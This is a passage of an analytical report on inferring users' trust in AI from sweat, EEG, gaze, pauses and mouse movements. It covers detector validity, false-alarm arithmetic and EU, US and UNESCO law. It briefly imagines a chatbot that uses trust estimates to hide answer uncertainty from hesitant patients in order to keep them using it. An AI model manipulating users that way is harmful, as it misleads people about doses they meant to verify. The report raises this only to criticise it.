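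The rule detects harmful reliance, which the software can observe, rather than the attitude behind it. Suppose a person correctly believes that the drone is right 50% of the time in fog, but thinks they would manage only 45% themselves. They choose the drone and get a cue for over-trust, although their trust is accurate and they have only underestimated their own ability. Another person might believe that the drone is right 95% of the time when it is right 80% of the time, and do worse than 80% alone. That person trusts the drone too much but is right to use it, and gets no cue. The software's response is useful in both cases, because the first person would do better without the drone and the second would do worse.

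The rule is hard to use elsewhere because it requires comparing $P_{\text{man}}$ with $P_{\text{auto}}$. The researchers knew when the drone was worse than its user because they controlled the weather. A chatbot would need a good confidence score for each answer and an estimate of how well the particular user would do without it. Software that estimates trust from body signals would also need the confidence score, because whether trust is excessive depends on how reliable the system is.

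### Arousal, workload and surprise

Skin conductance rises with stress, anxiety and mental effort. Akash and colleagues cite a text chat experiment in which both trust and mental workload affected it. In their own driving task, the reliable trials were easy because participants who had noticed the pattern could press "trust" each time. In the faulty trials, participants had to guess and often learned they were wrong. A classifier could therefore tell the two kinds of trial apart using signs of effort, frustration or surprise, without any information about trust.

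The EEG results are open to the same doubt. Several of the 12 common features came from electrodes over the central part of the head. Akash and colleagues support that choice with earlier studies that linked these regions to problem difficulty, anxiety and mental workload. Those studies make it more plausible that the electrodes picked up a real signal, but the signal could have reflected any of those three things rather than trust.

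In the health study, two signals suggested opposite changes in arousal. When a text had the AI label, the time between readers' heartbeats varied more, which Sun and colleagues associate with lower arousal. Readers' skin was also warmer, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign of higher arousal or stress. When a study measures several signals without firmly predicting how each should change, almost any pattern can seem to fit an explanation based on trust.

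An experiment could separate these explanations by varying trust and workload independently. People would use a reliable system and an unreliable one, each once with plenty of time and once under time pressure. A trust sensor should give different readings for the two systems and nearly the same reading with and without time pressure. If its trust estimate fell whenever people had to hurry, it would be measuring workload. None of the studies described here ran this test.

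Behaviour avoids some of these problems, but it can mislead because people sometimes rely on a system they don't trust. Software that tracked only choices would record a patient who reluctantly takes the dose a chatbot recommends as trusting the chatbot. Warning the patient to be more sceptical wouldn't help, because they are already sceptical and need another source of advice.

### How many warnings would be justified

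Even a valid detector would give mostly false alarms if excessive trust were uncommon. Suppose it recognises 75% of the moments when a user trusts an answer too much (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 75% of the others (its specificity). That is close to the accuracy reported for the Purdue sensor and the eye-movement model. Suppose also that users trust too much 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments:

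| | Too much trust | Not too much trust | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 75 | 225 | 300 |
| No alarm | 25 | 675 | 700 |

Only 75 of the 300 alarms, or 25%, are right. In general, for sensitivity $s$, specificity $t$ and a state that is present a share $b$ of the time, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-t)(1-b)}.$$

In an experiment where the state is present half the time, 75% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The Purdue task and the health study both had roughly balanced classes, so their accuracy figures don't show how often a product would warn people needlessly. If the state were present 10% of the time and sensitivity stayed the same, specificity would have to rise to about 92% for half of the alarms to be correct.

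Waiting for a second alarm helps if the alarms' errors are independent. Each alarm then multiplies the odds of excessive trust by 0.75/0.25 = 3, so two alarms turn odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. But if someone's palms are sweating because they are late for work, the sweating will probably set off both alarms. Counting them as separate evidence would repeat the mistake of the radiologists who counted the same shadow twice.

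The threshold in *CRiDiT* involves a similar trade-off. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1 and the estimate of it has a typical error of 0.2, with a bell-shaped distribution. With a threshold of 0.2, the software would wrongly report too much trust in 16% of the moments when trust was exactly right. Raising the threshold to 0.4 would cut that to 2%, but it would also cut the chance of detecting trust that was 0.3 too high from 69% to 31%. Errors in the estimate of the system's trustworthiness would make both figures worse.

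A trust detector would do better if it ran only when the AI's answer was already doubtful. If users were about to accept 100 of 200 doubtful answers without checking, the same detector would raise 100 alarms, 75 of them correct. Compared with warning users about all 200 answers, the detector would spare 75 people a needless warning but fail to warn 25 who needed one. It is therefore worth using only if a missed warning is less than three times as bad as a needless one. When the answer concerns a medicine dose, a missed warning is surely much worse than that. Warning everyone also requires no camera, headset or electrodes.

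## The ethics and law of inferring trust

Suppose trust sensors became accurate enough to tell, most of the time, when someone was relying on an AI too much. Whether anyone should use them would still depend on who gets the readings and what they do with them. Three imagined deployments differ on both points:

- A car follows the driver's gaze and gives a warning when the driver seems to rely too heavily on its driver-assistance system.
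- A chatbot times users' pauses and tracks their mouse movements to decide when to show that an answer is uncertain.
- An employer fits staff with EEG headbands and skin-conductance sensors to find out who distrusts the company's AI.

### Correcting trust or raising it

A developer can use the same measurement of users' trust to correct that trust or to raise it for profit. Suppose a patient hesitates over a chatbot's answer about a dose. A developer aiming for appropriate reliance would show the uncertainty if the answer was doubtful, and might add an excerpt from the medicine's leaflet if it was sound. A developer that earns more when people use the chatbot more could treat the hesitation as a sign that the patient is about to stop using it, and hide the uncertainty from people who were about to ring a pharmacist.

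In the *CRiDiT* formula, the first developer tries to close the gap between the user's trust $H$ and the trust the system deserves, $M$, while the second raises $H$ regardless of $M$. Exaggerated confidence scores mislead every user, but an estimate of $H$ would let a developer mislead only those who would otherwise have checked. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that the personalisation that makes assistants helpful also leaves people open to inappropriate influence.

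Defenders can reply that companies already learn a great deal from clicks and purchases, so the law should restrict harmful uses rather than the measurement itself. One such restriction would let a chatbot use its trust estimate to add a warning but never to remove one. An auditor could test compliance by asking the chatbot the same question with hesitant and with confident mouse movements, then comparing the displays. However, the rule would also prevent the chatbot from dropping a needless warning for someone who already distrusts good answers. A developer could also evade the rule by weakening the default warnings, so the default would have to depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

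Another problem with the employer's plan is that distrust may be justified. Suppose two clerks each review the same 100 AI recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The first clerk accepts them all. The second rejects 25, including 18 of the wrong ones. A perfect sensor would identify the second clerk as distrustful, although that clerk lets through only 2 errors instead of 20, while rejecting 7 correct recommendations. An employer that wants to know where its AI fails would learn more from the rejected recommendations than from the clerks' skin conductance.

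### Signals that people cannot easily control

People can choose what to say about an AI, but they have little control over their sweat or brain activity. They may not notice the recording either. A driver can see a camera and a worker can feel a headband, but a chatbot can track mouse movements without any visible sign. The readings are also hard to dispute, because a worker whose sensor suggests distrust has only their own word as evidence against it. Yet the reading could be wrong. Dechant and colleagues describe trust as an attitude, not an emotional state like anxiety, and note that it may produce no easily measurable bodily reaction.

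One reply is that monitoring is useful because people don't notice their own lapses. A driver who has stopped supervising the car may believe they are still paying attention. This is a good argument for monitoring drivers, who receive the warning themselves and can ignore it if it is wrong. It is a weak argument for monitoring employees, because their managers receive the readings.

Consent could answer the objection, but it is weak at work, where people who refuse may lose a promotion or a job. Refusal is especially awkward here because a worker who won't wear the sensor may seem to distrust the AI. A union or works council could negotiate for everyone, and the employer could agree to see only team averages. Averages would help in a large department, but in a team of four a manager could often guess whose reading had changed. An anonymous questionnaire would also measure how much the staff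 trust the AI, without sensors.

### Unequal errors and later uses

A trust sensor may make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The preamble to the EU's AI Act raises this concern about emotion recognition, noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Suppose two groups of 100 employees each include 10 people who distrust the AI. If the sensor wrongly flags 20% of the other 90 in the first group and 40% in the second, it wrongly flags 18 people in the first group and 36 in the second. The second group would then get twice as many needless interviews or training sessions.

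Managers also misjudge some people more than others, and a sensor's errors are at least easier to measure and correct. One way to correct them is to set a separate threshold for each group, but this requires knowing who belongs to which group, which is sensitive information when the groups differ in ethnicity or health. Adjusting the sensor to each person avoids this problem, but every employee would have to complete trials in which the right reading is already known.

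Data that a company collects for safety can later serve other purposes. After a crash, a manufacturer could use the car's records to argue that the driver had trusted the system too much, shifting blame from the product to the user. A supervisor who receives safety alarms may let them influence a performance review. The simplest protection is to process the signal on the spot and delete it. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation already requires this for drowsiness and distraction warning systems and bars third parties from accessing the data. Deletion works less well for an employer that wants to keep a record of who distrusts the AI.

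### When overreliance can kill

The case for monitoring is strongest where a lapse can be fatal. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by a phone game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also found that the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash.

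That finding supports checking whether drivers watch the road, but it doesn't show that a car needs to estimate their trust, because looking at a phone is dangerous whether the driver trusts the system or is bored. A trust estimate would help only with drivers who watch the road but assume the car will brake. Gaze alone may not identify these drivers.

The benefit of monitoring also depends on how much a better display could achieve without monitoring. The figures below are invented and are given in dangerous lapses per million hours of driving.

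| | No trust monitoring | Trust monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present display | 10 | 5 |
| Clearer display | 6 | 4.5 |

Compared with the present display, monitoring seems to prevent 5 lapses. If the manufacturer first improves the display, monitoring prevents only 1.5 more, so the question is whether preventing those 1.5 lapses justifies a million hours of observation. It may if each lapse could kill. For the chatbot, a clear warning on every doubtful dose would reach overtrusting patients without tracking anyone's mouse movements. The employer has no comparable danger to prevent, because its plan targets people who trust the AI too little.

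### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act regulates trust inference mainly through its rules on emotion recognition systems, which it defines as AI systems meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain that the Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere they are legal but count as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, accuracy testing and human oversight. Organisations that use these systems must also tell people when they are exposed to one.

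Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months but left the existing bans and the duty to inform on schedule. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to show compliance were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of those standards as published.

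| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

In December 2026, a company that infers customers' emotions has to tell them it does so but doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. A product already on sale in December 2027 can stay on sale without meeting those requirements until its design changes significantly.

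The duty to inform is modest. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the organisation must disclose that the system is operating but need not give its purpose. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) adds that a written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement can be enough, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The chatbot's developer could comply with a notice that discloses emotion recognition without mentioning trust or sales.

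### Is trust an emotion or an intention?

The Act doesn't mention trust, and its definition doesn't settle whether trust is included. The argument against including it begins with Lee and See, who treat trust as an attitude that shapes what a person intends to do. On their account, trust is not itself an intention. It doesn't have to be an emotion either, since someone can trust a drone without feeling anything in particular.

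The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest the opposite. They call for a wide reading of "emotions or intentions" and warn companies not to evade the ban by relabelling an emotion as an attitude. Their example, an angry attitude, is still an emotion, so it doesn't quite cover trust. Closer examples are systems that infer students' interest and attention, or employees' motivation and job satisfaction, which the guidelines treat as prohibited. Job satisfaction is an attitude towards work much as trust is an attitude towards a machine, so if the ban covers job satisfaction, it probably covers trust too.

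How trust is measured may also matter. In an example about online exams, the guidelines count anxiety and arousal, which both raise skin conductance, as emotions. A sensor that estimates trust from signs of anxiety arguably infers an emotion first, whatever the final score is called.

A system that predicts what a user is about to do is harder to defend. If the chatbot predicts from a pause that the patient will accept the dose without checking, it has inferred something very like an intention. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include the similar case of a police body camera that uses posture and movement to assess whether someone is likely to start a fight.

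The Act's definition of emotion recognition, which governs the high-risk category and the duty to inform, includes intentions, but the text of the workplace ban mentions only emotions. The European Commission reads intentions into the ban for consistency, but an employer could contest that in court. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

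### Are gaze, typing and mouse movements biometric data?

Under the AI Act, biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. They don't have to identify anyone. The Commission's 2025 guidelines list eye tracking, keystrokes, heartbeats and EEG as examples, and its 2026 draft adds click patterns. The definition fairly clearly covers data from the car's gaze camera and the employer's headbands.

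Mouse movements appear on neither list, but they are similar to click patterns, and the lists are not exhaustive. Pauses are harder to classify, because typing rhythm is a behavioural characteristic, whereas an eight-second gap between an answer and the next message could come from an ordinary server log. According to both documents, the content of a message is not biometric. These rules therefore don't cover a chatbot that detects doubt from the words "are you sure?", but they may cover one that infers it from how the user types.

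This distinction favours the method that Okamura and Yamada used with the simulated drone, because it relied only on people's choices. A record of choices is probably not biometric, although neither set of guidelines discusses such records.

### How narrow the exceptions are

The European Commission interprets the workplace and education exceptions strictly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not property. The employer must show an explicit need, limit the monitoring in time and scale, and consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Neither general monitoring of stress nor a system for detecting burnout qualifies. Measuring stress or poor concentration may qualify when employees operate dangerous machines or handle dangerous chemicals, but the employer may not then use the data to assess their performance.

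This test involves much the same question as the ethical comparison of displays. A chemical company that wanted to monitor its plant operators' trust in an automated controller would have to explain why a clearer display or an extra check would not be enough.

Human oversight of high-risk systems must address automation bias, so an employer could argue that it has to detect excessive trust to comply. That wouldn't show that it needs body sensors, because it can also address the bias with training, planted test errors or records of which recommendations staff accept.

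Outside workplaces and education, a provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk category by showing that its system performs only a narrow task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's behaviour, interests or similar traits. Estimating an identifiable user's trust looks like profiling, so the chatbot probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. Showing the estimate only to the driver probably wouldn't keep the car out of the high-risk category either. The European Commission's 2026 draft treats a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood as high-risk even if nobody else sees the result.

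The draft, dated 19 May 2026, could still change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of the year as the target for the final version.

### Data protection law

A system that the AI Act does not ban may still break other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out. The most important is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives extra protection to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone and data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions and religious beliefs.

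The GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive only when it is used to identify someone, so its category is narrower than the AI Act's. Mouse movements could be biometric data under the AI Act because they reveal behaviour, but not sensitive data under the GDPR if nobody uses them to identify the user. EEG or heart recordings may still be sensitive under the GDPR if they reveal something about the person's health.

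Even ordinary personal data need a legal basis under the GDPR. The company must state its purpose, collect no more than it needs and not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. The chatbot's developer would therefore have to disclose why it tracks users' movements, which fills a gap in the AI Act. The employer would struggle to rely on consent, because European data protection authorities consider it unlikely that employees can give it freely.

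The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that the changes still had to go through the legislative process and that disagreement had delayed a vote in the Council.

### US states and UNESCO

Legal protection in the United States depends on the state and the type of sensor. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. It requires written consent, and people can sue over violations. The Act could cover a car camera that maps the driver's face, but it does not list skin conductance or mouse movements. Employers can obtain this consent through a release that employees sign as a condition of employment, a kind of consent that European authorities distrust.

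Several states have since added neural data to their privacy laws, but they define it differently. California's 2024 amendment covers measurements of central or peripheral nervous system activity but excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. It clearly covers data from the employer's EEG headbands. It may also cover skin conductance, which measures the activity of sweat glands controlled by peripheral nerves. It does not cover mouse movements. Connecticut's 2025 law covers only the central nervous system, so it probably excludes skin conductance.

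Colorado's 2024 law covers data from both the central and peripheral nervous systems, but protects the data only when someone uses them, or intends to use them, for identification. Colorado and Connecticut also exclude people acting as employees from these consumer rights, whereas California's privacy law includes them. The employer in the example could therefore face stricter rules for the same headband in California than in Colorado.

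UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers brain recordings, and also other body data, such as eye movements, when someone uses that data to infer mental states, so it fits trust inference better than most of the state laws do. It warns against using neurotechnology at work to monitor productivity or profile employees, and calls for explicit consent and transparency. But it is a recommendation to governments, so an employee could not sue under it.

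### The three deployments under EU law

| | Settled | Open to interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car | Detecting fatigue is not emotion recognition | Whether a warning about overreliance infers an intention or only observes where the driver looks |
| Chatbot | The workplace and education ban does not cover private use at home; the GDPR applies if the data relate to an identifiable user | Whether mouse movements and pauses are biometric; whether trust is an emotion or intention |
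| Employer | The ban covers workplaces; finding out who distrusts the AI is neither a medical nor a safety purpose | Whether trust is an emotion for the purposes of the ban |

How the law treats the car depends on the car's design. The 2026 draft places a system that detects loss of focus, through drowsiness or sudden illness, outside the high-risk category, even though it tracks gaze and facial expressions. By the same reasoning, an alarm that sounds when the driver has not looked at the road for a few seconds should also fall outside it. A system that scores the driver's trust carries more legal risk. If the driver is at work, for example in a taxi or lorry, the vehicle is a workplace and the ban could apply. The operator would then need the safety exception and could not use the readings to judge the driver's performance.

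It is also unclear who would have to inform a private driver, because the duty falls on whoever uses the system professionally. The manufacturer might have the duty if it runs the system as a connected service, but perhaps nobody does if all the processing stays in the car.

The chatbot's legal status can change without any change to the software. In an example from the 2025 guidelines, a language-learning app with emotion recognition is legal when someone chooses it at home but prohibited when a school requires it. If trust counts as an emotion, a chatbot that infers it from mouse movements would also be prohibited once a school or employer tells people to use it. A developer that used these inferences to suppress warnings could also break the Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation, but only if the ban's conditions, including significant harm, were met.

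The employer has the weakest case. Even if a court held that trust is not an emotion, the GDPR would still apply, and national laws can protect workers further. From December 2027, the system would probably also be high-risk under a separate category for AI that monitors workers' performance and behaviour. According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the draft guidelines exclude tools that support workers without pressing them to be more productive, if only the worker sees the output. This exclusion could cover a private reminder to check a doubtful recommendation, but not an employer's list of distrustful staff.
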